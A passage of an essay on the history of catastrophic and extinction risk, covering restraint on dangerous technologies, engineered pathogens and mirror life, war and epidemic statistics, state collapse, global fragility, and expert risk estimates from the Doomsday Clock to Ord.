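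Nobody has announced the birth of a gene-edited baby outside He Jiankui's trial, so this restraint has mostly held, though in 2025 some American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing. One breach in a decade is a good record when the harm falls on a few children, but it would be inadequate for a technology that can kill millions of people the first time someone breaks the rules.

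### Fossil fuels

Almost anyone can burn coal, and much of the world's prosperity has depended on burning it for two centuries. That dependence explains why emissions have been hard to control better than ignorance does, since scientists have understood the basic mechanism of global warming for more than a hundred years. Outsiders can also estimate a country's emissions quite well from its energy statistics.

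The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the weak point in efforts to limit emissions, because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025.

Even so, efforts to control emissions haven't failed completely. Many of the most frightening forecasts assumed the highest of four standard emissions scenarios. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judges that the world is now heading for somewhere between the two lowest, partly because people acted to reduce emissions. This change made the world safer. Scientists have also narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but Ord treats that as separate good news, because it only showed that the worst cases had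 been less likely all along.

| Technology | Who could build it | Worth to them | Could others see a breach? | Agreement | Did they keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | States with good microbiologists | Little to the United States, much to Soviet leaders | Hardly | Total ban without inspections | Most did; the Soviet Union and Iraq did not |
| CFCs | A small number of chemical companies | Moderate, with substitutes on the way | Yes, from air samples | Binding phase-out | Almost entirely |
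| Recombinant DNA | A few laboratories | High, but waiting cost little | Mostly, through grants and journals | A pause, then safety rules | Apparently yes |
| Germline editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Little so far | Perhaps only after a birth | Scientists' statements and some national laws | One known breach |
| Fossil fuels | Almost anyone | Enormous | Yes | Targets without penalties | Emissions kept rising |

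### Whether restraint works only when it is cheap

One reading of the table is that people gave up what they could easily do without. Biological weapons, which the two superpowers considered at about the same time, fit this reading well. American leaders stopped developing them, having decided they were of little use, while Soviet leaders thought they were valuable and cheated on the treaty banning them.

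Looking for counterexamples, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three technologies that people held back despite large benefits:

- Reflecting sunlight away from the earth might prevent $1–10 trillion of climate damage a year and would cost perhaps a thousandth of that, but no country has done it, and scientists and campaigners have blocked most research.
- Many countries have banned nuclear power or regulated it so heavily that few companies want to build it.
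- During the covid pandemic, nobody ran a trial that deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers until regulators had already approved several vaccines, although earlier trials might have saved many thousands of lives.

These are real sacrifices, but AI Impacts doubts that anyone could have collected most of the money. For example, a cooler climate benefits everybody a little, whereas an oil company keeps the profit from its oil. So the cases show that societies can forgo large benefits, but they don't show that a powerful company or government can forgo its own.

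Strict controls can also target the wrong technology. Coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which puts the eventual death toll from Chernobyl at about 4,000. Countries that stopped building reactors and burned more coal instead probably made their people less safe.

Another problem with the claim that restraint works only for technologies of little worth is that restraint can itself lower their worth. Nuclear plants stayed expensive partly because companies built too few of them to learn how to build them cheaply. Maas also observes that once a government has abandoned a weapon, people tend to assume it never had much promise. A fair test would judge a technology's worth by what decision-makers expected to gain from it before they gave it up. Maas thinks that treaty commitments, public pressure and fears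 about risk decided a few cases. It is much harder to find a government that gave up a technology it believed it needed to survive.

### Engineered pathogens

The 1972 convention was meant mainly to restrain governments, because hardly anyone else could have built a serious biological weapon at the time. That has become less true. In 2002 a team in New York State announced that it had made poliovirus from pieces of DNA bought by mail order, after about three years of work. In 2017 a Canadian team reported making horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox, in about six months for roughly $100,000. Both teams were highly skilled, but Ord points out that people with less training and simpler laboratories can soon repeat the newest techniques. Companies that sell DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, but most countries don't require them to.

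Still, no small group has ever caused mass death with a pathogen. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to kill on a huge scale. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo but harmed nobody, apparently because they had used a harmless vaccine strain. This fits the finding mentioned earlier that difficult research, more than scarce materials, has held back biological weapons.

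AI could make that skill less scarce by giving beginners expert advice. Hong and colleagues tested this in a physical laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI chatbots and the internet or the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

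There were too few successes for the main result to show whether AI had a small or moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). So chatbots of that generation did not turn beginners into competent virologists. AI systems have improved a lot since then, and people who already have some training might gain either more or less from them than beginners do.

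Pathogens can also kill people by accident. In 1937 Abram Berlin, a Soviet weapons researcher, caught plague from his own experiment, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, so it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 1978 smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

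The covid pandemic may belong on this list. Ord describes credible investigations as about evenly split on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, though many virologists think it more likely that people caught it from animals. He is surprised that the possibility of a laboratory escape changed so little. He says "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or easier to catch to study it, carried on more or less as before. The United States had paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written stricter rules. Neither pause applied to laboratories abroad that don't depend on American money.

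### Mirror life

Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and every known organism uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Kate Adamala and two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build one. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might hardly respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. It could then spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and crops.

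Mirror bacteria bear on extinction more directly than most biological dangers do. An ordinary epidemic needs infected people to carry it, so an isolated island has some protection. A mirror bacterium that lives in the environment could reach the island without infected people and destroy its food as well. The scientists' case rests on inference, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, and it is unclear how well one would feed itself when so many nutrients are in the wrong form for it.

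"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," a 2024 paper in Science, estimated that building a mirror cell, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural cells, would take at least another decade. Several of the scientists who wrote it had hoped to create mirror cells but gave up the idea. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating them. Much of the remaining debate is about how far research should go, since mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs and some of the tools for producing them would also help to build a mirror cell.

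Mirror life is so far a counterexample to Collingridge, because scientists foresaw the danger while stopping was still easy. It also fits the suspicion that restraint works when people give up little by it. Chemists can already make small mirror molecules without a mirror organism, and no company or army depends on having one. The restraint is largely voluntary, and we will only learn how well it holds if the last steps toward making a mirror organism become easy.

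### When fewer people are enough

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. If causing mass death comes to require only a laboratory instead of a state, and then perhaps only one trained person, far more groups could do it. Ord argues that very few people want to release a catastrophic pathogen, but that as more people become able to, it becomes more likely that at least one of them wants to.

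If each of N groups has a chance r of making an attempt in a given year, and they decide independently, then

chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − r)^N.

Suppose that twenty governments can make a weapon and each has a one in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. The chance of an attack is about 0.2% a year. If 100,000 small groups can also make it, and each is a hundred times less likely than a government to try using it, the chance of an attempt by at least one group is about 9.5% a year. Even if police stop 95% of these plots, the chance that one gets through is about 0.5% a year, more than twice the risk from governments. These numbers are invented, but they show how control can weaken even when every government obeys the convention. Member states must also ban the weapons at home, but to enforce the ban they have to find private laboratories, which is much harder than passing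 a law.

Accidents increase in the same way, even when nobody intends harm. Ten times as many laboratories working on dangerous viruses will have roughly ten times as many escapes, unless each laboratory becomes safer.

The weakest assumption is that skill and willingness are independent. Learning to engineer a virus usually takes years of study among colleagues, and people who complete it may be unusually unlikely to want mass murder. One possible exception is Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory. The FBI concluded that he sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though some of his colleagues and outside experts doubt it. If AI or simpler equipment shortens the training, the training will screen out fewer people who want to commit mass murder.

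Defences may also improve. Ord is hopeful about routine genetic sequencing of waste water, which could reveal an unknown pathogen before anyone falls ill, and about filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air. Neither requires knowing who made the pathogen or persuading people to change their behaviour much. Scientists also produced several covid vaccines within a year, when most experts had expected it to take at least two. But governments have spent little on preparing for the next pandemic.

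The trend therefore differs between governments and everyone else. Governments probably pose less biological danger to one another than in the 1980s, when the Soviet programme was at its height, although nobody can inspect Russia's military laboratories to confirm this. Control over everyone else has probably weakened, because many more people can now do work that once required a state or a leading laboratory.

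Most people who want to kill many strangers have a cause or community they want to survive, so r is far smaller for an attempt to kill everyone than for mass murder. To cause extinction, a pathogen would also have to reach every refuge, which is difficult even for someone who is trying.

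## Wars, epidemics and the chance of civilisational collapse

Records of wars, epidemics and the collapse of states go back centuries, to long before nuclear weapons or genetically engineered viruses were possible. No recorded war or epidemic has come close to killing everyone. The records can help show whether medium-sized disasters have become more or less frequent, but the size of the worst possible disaster may follow a different trend. Wars could become less frequent, for example, while the worst possible war becomes deadlier.

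### Whether large wars have become rarer

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that almost every kind of violence has declined. By his figures, battle killed nearly 300 of every 100,000 people a year at the height of the Second World War, and fewer than one in the early 2000s. The economist Michael Spagat summarises Pinker's view as being that war has declined jaggedly and reversibly, mostly after 1945. In Pinker's view, human nature has stayed much the same, including its dark side, but trade and strong states have given people less reason to fight. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) also found that this risk fell after the Second World War and again after the Cold War.

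Hardly anyone denies that the decades after 1945 were calmer than the three decades before. People disagree about whether a huge war became less likely or we were just lucky.

Luck is hard to rule out because war deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large events account for much of the total. Suppose that war normally kills 50,000 people a year, but each year also has a 1% chance of a war that kills 50 million. The long-run average is about 550,000 deaths a year, and about nine-tenths of them come from the big wars. The chance of eighty years without a big war is 45%, and the average over those years would be 50,000 deaths a year, an eleventh of the long-run average. If a treaty halved the risk of a big war to 0.5% a year, the chance of eighty years without one would rise to 67%. Such a run is only one and a half times as likely with the treaty as without it, so it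 is very weak evidence that the treaty works.

In the 1940s, Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, proposed that wars break out at random at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law, a heavy-tailed pattern in which a tenfold increase in size always makes a war rarer by the same factor. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset tested this model on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that it fitted well. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reports that, among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the frequency of wars of size x is proportional to x^−1.53. The chance that a war is at least that large then falls in proportion to x^−0.53, so wars with at least ten times the deaths are only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset calculates that if the heights of Americans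 followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

Clauset called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars that began | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| of which 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

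Clauset then simulated many alternative histories in which nothing had changed in 1945. He kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. About 62% of these histories contained a spell at least as peaceful as the one after 1939, and about 11% contained one as violent as 1914–1939. He concluded that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

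This doesn't show that the danger stayed the same. The average gap between large wars doubled, yet the test couldn't distinguish a real change from chance, partly because, as Clauset acknowledges, so few of the 95 wars were large. A simpler test gives a much lower probability. If large wars had kept arriving at random at the earlier rate of one every 6.2 years, the chance of five or fewer in 64 years would have been only about 6%. Clauset's figure is 62% because his simulations also draw on the sizes of the post-war wars and count a quiet spell anywhere in the record. But the 6% overstates the evidence for a change, because people chose the starting date knowing how peaceful the following decades had been.

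Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including some mass killings by dictators. Those with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. At that rate there is a 52% chance of sixty years without one, so a gap of that length is no evidence of progress. They also found that averaging the recorded death tolls understates the danger. The data fit a curve so heavy-tailed that its average would be infinite, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than there are. Once they built that limit into the curve, its average death toll was at least one and a half times that of the recorded conflicts.

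Much of the disagreement with Pinker is about whether to measure wars by deaths or by the share of the world's population killed. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people, when the world had about 240 million. Scaled to the population of 2015, that is about 390 million, more than five times the toll of the Second World War. The 13 million figure could also be ten times too high, because it relies on a tax census taken after the rebellion had scattered the tax collectors. Cirillo and Taleb object that scaling inflates the death tolls of ancient wars and so makes violence seem to decline. Clauset adds that scaling treats everyone in the world as equally likely to contribute to a war, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier.

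For extinction, though, the natural measure of a war is the share of humanity it killed. By that measure, wars that killed the equivalent of 5 million people today came about 35 years apart, and the chance of sixty years without one falls from 52% to 18%. This gives Pinker a little support.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a darker conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found that states started conflicts about four times as often by the end of the Cold War as in 1815, and that the rate then fell by more than half, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). Part of the rise may reflect the growing number of states. He found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that, if people go on fighting fifty wars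 a century, there is a 13% chance per century that one of them will kill more than 1% of humanity in battle. Leaders dislike losing, so they make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable and end up in a war nobody planned. Braumoeller found that groups of states with a shared order, such as the Western alliance, keep the peace among themselves, but he thought they made war with rival groups more likely.

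Spagat considers Braumoeller's case for an unchanging distribution of war sizes weak. Braumoeller failed to find a difference between the slopes of the power laws before and after the Second World War, and then treated the two distributions as identical. With so few large wars, a test could easily miss a real difference. Two other studies estimated when the pattern most likely changed. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) used the whole range of war sizes, whereas Clauset and Braumoeller had concentrated on the largest. They found that 1950 was the most likely date for a change for the better. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) also reports a break around 1950, along with others around 1910, the 1830s and 1994. These studies make it more likely than not that wars between states became less deadly after about 1950, but they can't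 show that the change will last.

Recent years have been much worse. Uppsala University's Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023, and they included clashes between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. According to *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), battles involving states killed more people in the last five years than in the twenty before.

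Even so, 244,600 deaths are about three for every 100,000 people alive, roughly a hundredth of Pinker's rate for the Second World War. The number of conflicts has risen since 2010, so any claim made then that war was dying out was wrong on that measure. A total for all conflicts doesn't show whether the chance of a world war has also risen, because that depends on which states are fighting.

These series also can't give the chance of a war that kills everyone. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as large as the Second World War. A war that killed everyone would kill about 500 times as many people as died in battle in that war. If Clauset's power law held at that size, such a war would be about 27 times as rare, so the chance of extinction would be about 2% per century. This figure means very little, because soldiers in these wars died from bullets, shells and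 disease at the front, and no army could kill everyone that way. A war that caused extinction would have to kill people mainly through famine or some other worldwide effect, and none of the 95 wars is an example of this. Spagat makes a similar objection to Braumoeller, who extends his curves to wars a hundred or a thousand times larger than any in the data.

Large wars may have become rarer since 1950, but nuclear weapons have made the worst possible war much deadlier. In 1926 no war could have starved people on every continent, whereas nuclear winter after a war between the United States and Russia could now leave about 5 billion people without food.

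### Epidemics since 1600

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles a worldwide dataset of epidemics over four centuries. It measures an epidemic's intensity as the number of deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration. It estimates separately how often epidemics broke out and how their probability fell as intensity rose. The rate of outbreaks varied widely over time, but the distribution of intensities kept much the same shape, with a heavy tail, which means that an epidemic several times worse than a bad one is rarer, but not much rarer.

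The most intense epidemic in Marani and colleagues' data is the influenza of 1918–1920, which killed between 1% and 5% of humanity. They estimate that an epidemic this intense would now occur about once in 400 years (95% range 332 to 489). That is about 0.25% a year, or 22% over a century. They also think the yearly probability could as much as triple in the coming decades, as environmental change exposes people to more animal diseases.

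Today's epidemic risk is low by historical standards. In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues put the yearly probability of an epidemic like that of 1918 at between 0.27% and 1.75%, depending on the date since 1600. The present figure is about the lowest in that period, and the possible tripling would still leave it at less than half the peak. The likely reasons for the low risk are clean water, vaccines, antibiotics and better nutrition, all of which depend on functioning governments and factories.

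The measure also doesn't capture the total death toll of a slow epidemic. HIV has killed more than 40 million people, but its intensity is low because those deaths are spread over more than four decades. A slow epidemic of an incurable disease could in principle kill more people than influenza did and still rank below it.

More frequent epidemics are not necessarily deadlier. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* lists 1,185 epidemics between 1990 and 2019, and shows that they became more frequent in many poorer countries. Most were small outbreaks of familiar diseases, and better reporting probably explains some of the increase.

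The conference abstract also estimates that, if it takes a year to develop a vaccine or treatment and start distributing it, a pandemic that kills most of the world's population should occur on average within 12,000 years, a chance of a little under 1% per century. Like the 2% figure for war, this estimate extrapolates beyond the data, because no epidemic in the data since 1600 killed anywhere near half of humanity. In the closest example, which was regional, European diseases, together with war and enslavement, killed perhaps 90% of the people of the Americas in the century or so after 1492. Whole societies collapsed, but their descendants live there today.

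An epidemic tends to slow as it kills people, because the survivors become immune or live too far apart to catch the disease. A natural disease is therefore much more likely to cause collapse than extinction. Air travel has made it easier for a disease to cause such a collapse. Engineered pathogens might not share the limits of natural ones, but we cannot judge their risk from four centuries of natural epidemics.

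### How states age and fall

Researchers mostly look to ancient states for evidence on collapse. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied such states with survival analysis, which doctors use to study how the risk of death changes with age. Their data cover 324 premodern states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. They estimated that a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two hundred years and then levelled off, whereas an adult human's risk of death doubles about every six or seven years. Some states lasted for millennia.

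Scheffer and colleagues infer that something weakens states from inside over a couple of centuries. Droughts, invasions and coups often bring down a weakened state, but similar shocks do little harm to a healthy one. For example, Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, describes two similar droughts in the Maya city of Caracol. The city got through the first with few signs of trouble, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to have been that war and inequality had already damaged Caracol by then.

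The levelling off after two hundred years is harder to interpret. States may stop getting weaker at that age, or the fragile ones may have disappeared by then, leaving a hardier group.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp draws on more than 400 societies to develop a theory of why states and empires collapse. He calls them "Goliaths" because a few people dominate the rest by force. They arose where rulers could seize stored grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving. In his account, elites then take more and more wealth, which breeds corruption, infighting and popular anger, until a shock causes collapse. Ordinary people were often better off afterwards. Skeletons suggest that people in western Europe grew taller after the fall of Rome. Kemp doesn't expect a modern collapse to leave people better off, because rulers now have nuclear weapons and most people can no longer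 produce their own food.

Historians have long disputed both parts of this story. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), Bryan Ward-Perkins described how good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins largely disappeared from much of the western empire, and how cattle became smaller. Taller skeletons don't contradict that, because a smaller population can have more meat and milk per person and still lose most of its trade and comforts. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, objects to the word "collapse". The Maya abandoned many of their great cities, but millions of people speak Mayan languages today. Kemp's mechanism is also hard to test, because the archaeological evidence of inequality is uneven and inequality tends to rise in states that survive as well as in those that fall.

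A more basic problem with applying this record to the modern world is that none of the 324 endings was a worldwide collapse or threatened humanity. The Maya crisis, for example, did not affect China. A state could also end because a neighbour conquered it or a new dynasty took over, while its farmers kept paying taxes to the new rulers. Today's economy connects nearly everyone, so there is only one comparable case to study, and it has not ended.

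The University of Exeter quotes Scheffer's view that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the forces that brought down states for millennia. This is reasonable, but the quote doesn't include a probability. Ancient farmers had little stored food, no vaccines and no way to ship grain from another continent, so they were more exposed to a bad harvest than most people are now. But they knew how to grow food without electricity. So although ancient states are a fair guide to how rulers and subjects behave under pressure, they are poor evidence of what happens when a world of specialists loses its suppliers.

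### Fragility in a connected world

The case that collapse has become more likely starts from people's dependence on suppliers. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argues that technology could ruin civilisation even if nobody invents a weapon like Bostrom's black ball. As an economy becomes more complex, people rely on more links for basic needs, and competition puts companies that pay for spare capacity at a disadvantage. Each company therefore has good reason to hold less stock, but together these decisions produce a system that works well until too many parts fail at once.

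This dependence has grown greatly since 1926, when most of the world's people lived by farming. Only about a quarter of workers do today. Roughly half of humanity eats food grown with nitrogen fertiliser made in factories, mostly from natural gas. About 12% of world trade passes through the Suez Canal, which a single ship blocked for six days in March 2021 after running aground. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million computers within hours and stopped airlines, hospitals and banks on several continents. The failure hit so many places at once because they all used the same software.

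Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues made a similar argument in *Synchronous Failure* (2015). They described how stresses build up slowly in different systems and then cause crises at about the same time, because the systems are connected and increasingly alike. Their example was 2008, when food and oil prices rose steeply just before the banking crisis. Deogin (2022), in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, imagines a deadlier combination, in which a pandemic spreads through international trade, governments cut transport to stop it, and the cuts cause famine in countries where climate change has already damaged the harvest. An analyst who examined the disease, the transport cuts and the bad harvest separately might find that people could survive each one.

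Trade between regions can make hunger much rarer but more widespread when it happens. As a simple model, suppose ten regions each have a 10% chance of a failed harvest in any year, and failures are independent. If the regions don't trade, at least one of them goes hungry in 65% of years. If they share their grain, and there is enough for everybody unless five or more harvests fail, hunger occurs only about once in 600 years, but then all ten regions go short together. Five failures at once would be much more common if a single cause, such as a volcanic eruption that dims the sun, could spoil harvests everywhere.

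Environmental limits could be such a cause. Kemp reports that 1.5 to 2°C of warming is likely to cross six of sixteen climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a change, such as the melting of an ice sheet, keeps itself going. He also warns that if countries offset warming by spraying particles into the stratosphere, and a nuclear war or pandemic stopped the flights, decades of suppressed warming would arrive within a few years, on top of the first disaster.

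This argument rests mostly on mechanisms and small incidents. Ships were moving through the canal again within a week, and most of the computers were working within days. These incidents show that failures can spread quickly, but none of the failures became impossible to stop.

### Reserves, substitutes and copies

The argument that the risk of collapse has fallen has better statistics. Famines killed more than 900,000 people a year on average between the 1870s and the 1970s, and about 75,000 a year in the decades after 1980, according to the famine researcher Alex de Waal. Our World in Data's figures show that natural disasters killed about half a million people a year in the 1920s and around 40,000 to 50,000 a year in recent decades, even though the world's population has roughly quadrupled. Warnings, roads, sturdier buildings and grain brought in from elsewhere account for most of the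 decline.

The world also has cereal stocks equal to about 30% of a year's use. China holds roughly half of them, and that half would help other countries only if China shared or sold it. Farmers feed a large part of the grain harvest to animals, and people could eat much of that grain in an emergency.

When a supply does fail, buyers often find another. Russia provided more than 40% of the European Union's imported gas in 2021 and about 15% in 2023. Prices soared and some factories closed, but the EU avoided widespread blackouts. The covid pandemic was a harsher test because it disrupted nearly every country in the same few months. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, yet farmers harvested a record cereal crop that year.

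Knowledge is much harder to lose than it was a century ago. In the 1920s perhaps a third of adults could read, and now almost nine in ten can. A full copy of the English Wikipedia takes up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card, and libraries on every inhabited continent hold textbooks of medicine, farming and engineering. A manual doesn't replace an experienced welder or a supply of welding rods, but Europeans after the fall of Rome had far less written knowledge to work from.

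These figures have the same weakness as the war statistics, because famine deaths are also heavy-tailed. The Chinese famine of 1959–1961 killed around 30 million people, as many as would die in four centuries at 75,000 a year. A single comparable famine would wipe out the apparent progress. There are good reasons to think such famines have become less likely, since governments caused most of the worst ones through war or policy, and relief agencies now learn of shortages early. But these reasons hold only while the rest of the world is functioning, because no country could send help if all of them needed it at once.

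The two cases are partly about different events. There is strong evidence that local and national disasters have become less deadly. A worldwide collapse has never happened, so its frequency can't be measured. In 1926 a failure that brought down industry and trade everywhere was hardly possible, because so many people lived outside them, but it is possible now. The chance of a worldwide collapse has therefore probably risen from almost nothing, though nobody can say how high it is or whether it is still rising. Nuclear weapons support this judgement, since they could destroy many centres of the economy in one day, however robust it may be against strikes and storms.

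### Whether survivors would recover

Collapse leads to extinction only if it kills everyone or leaves too few people for humanity to survive. In a 2020 essay on the EA Forum, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered three collapses. The first killed half the population and left buildings and machines intact. The second killed 90% and the third 99.99%, both with widespread destruction and a damaged climate. Even the third would leave about 800,000 people alive. She thought humanity was unlikely to die out as a direct result of any of them.

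One reason is the food left behind. Stocks that would feed eight billion people for a few months would spoil before 800,000 could finish them, and survivors who could reach them would have time to learn to farm or fish. Another reason is that extinction requires every group to die out. If there were a hundred separate groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be about one in 38,000. This again assumes that the groups die out independently. Ten years without summer, or a disease that lived in the soil, would threaten them all, so the true chance could be far higher.

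Survival also doesn't guarantee recovery. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Seth Baum and thirteen co-authors separate the return of farming from the return of industry. People began farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors would take it up again if the climate allowed. The industrial revolution happened only once, so it's harder to know whether it was likely or a fluke. Survivors would find much less coal and oil near the surface than the first industrial societies did. But they would also find refined steel, copper and aluminium in the ruins, and they would know from the start that engines, vaccines and electricity were possible. In *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023), Haydn Belfield also treats survival and recovery as separate questions and is cautiously hopeful about both.

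A long delay in rebuilding would matter less than it might seem. The survival record of early humans is unusually relevant here because they too lived in small populations without modern technology. At the one-in-ten ceiling on natural risk, one in 87,000 a year, the chance of extinction over 10,000 years of rebuilding would be about 11%. At the lower ceiling for the whole genus *Homo*, it would be about 1%. However, early humans had skills that most survivors of a modern collapse would lack, and they did not live among reactors, leaking chemical plants or leftover weapons.

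If these views are roughly right, most of the extinction risk from collapse comes from a second disaster. A population of a few million, scattered and hungry, could die out in an epidemic or a volcanic winter that today's eight billion would survive. Even a full recovery would bring back the original danger, because a society that rebuilt its industry would sooner or later rediscover nuclear fission and genetic engineering. It might develop them more carefully if it remembered why the previous civilisation had collapsed, but it might remember only that the first to have the weapons had dominated the world.

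## What experts and forecasters have estimated, and when

Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk, and people who want a number usually ask experts. The questions, the time spans and the experts have all changed since 1947, so a higher figure may only mean that the experts asked were more worried. A steady rise would be some evidence of a rising risk if experts had answered the same question for a century.

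### The Doomsday Clock

The longest-running expert judgement is the Doomsday Clock. Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 and introduced the Clock in 1947, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew it for the magazine's cover and chose seven minutes to midnight because it looked right to her. The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands until he died in 1973. A board of experts now sets the Clock each year after consulting sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates.

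| Year | Time to midnight | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | The Clock first appeared |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | Both superpowers had tested thermonuclear devices |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | The superpowers banned most nuclear tests |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Talks between the superpowers had broken down |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The Cold War ended and arsenals shrank |
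| 2020 | 100 seconds | Arms control weakened and the climate worsened |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Treaties were expiring, and the board also cited climate change, AI and disinformation |

The Doomsday Clock was set at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, its closest setting so far (University of Chicago, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026). But its settings can't be converted into probabilities. The 1991 setting of 17 minutes was twelve times as far from midnight, yet the Bulletin's board doesn't claim that the world is now twelve times as dangerous. The Clock stood at seven minutes in 1947, when the United States had about a dozen bombs, and again in 1980, when the world had more than 50,000 warheads. It also stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis, which ended before the Bulletin could respond.

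The Daily Beast's *Doomsday Clock Inches Closer to Midnight Than Ever Before* (2026) describes midnight as a point of extreme global danger rather than a prediction of an actual apocalypse, so midnight doesn't mean extinction. The board that sets the Clock moves the hands according to whether governments have dealt with the threats, and since 2007 it has counted climate change as well as nuclear weapons. It also wants to influence those governments. The Clock is a fair record of whether one group of experts believed that leaders were behaving better or worse than a few years earlier, but its settings in 1953 and 2026 aren't comparable measurements.

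### From Rees to Ord

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave one of the best-known estimates, that our present civilisation had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to 2100. This was his personal judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. The estimate covers any collapse of civilisation, even one that left a billion people alive, though writers sometimes treat it as an even chance of extinction.

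In July 2008, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute informally surveyed attendees at a conference on global catastrophes. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%, according to *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. The attendees were probably more worried about catastrophes than most scientists are.

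Ord, who worked at the same institute, published his own table in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, within a hundred years.

| Hazard | Oxford survey, 2008 (extinction by 2100) | Ord, 2020 (existential catastrophe within 100 years) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | No separate figure |
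| Nuclear war | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 19% | 1 in 6 (about 17%) |

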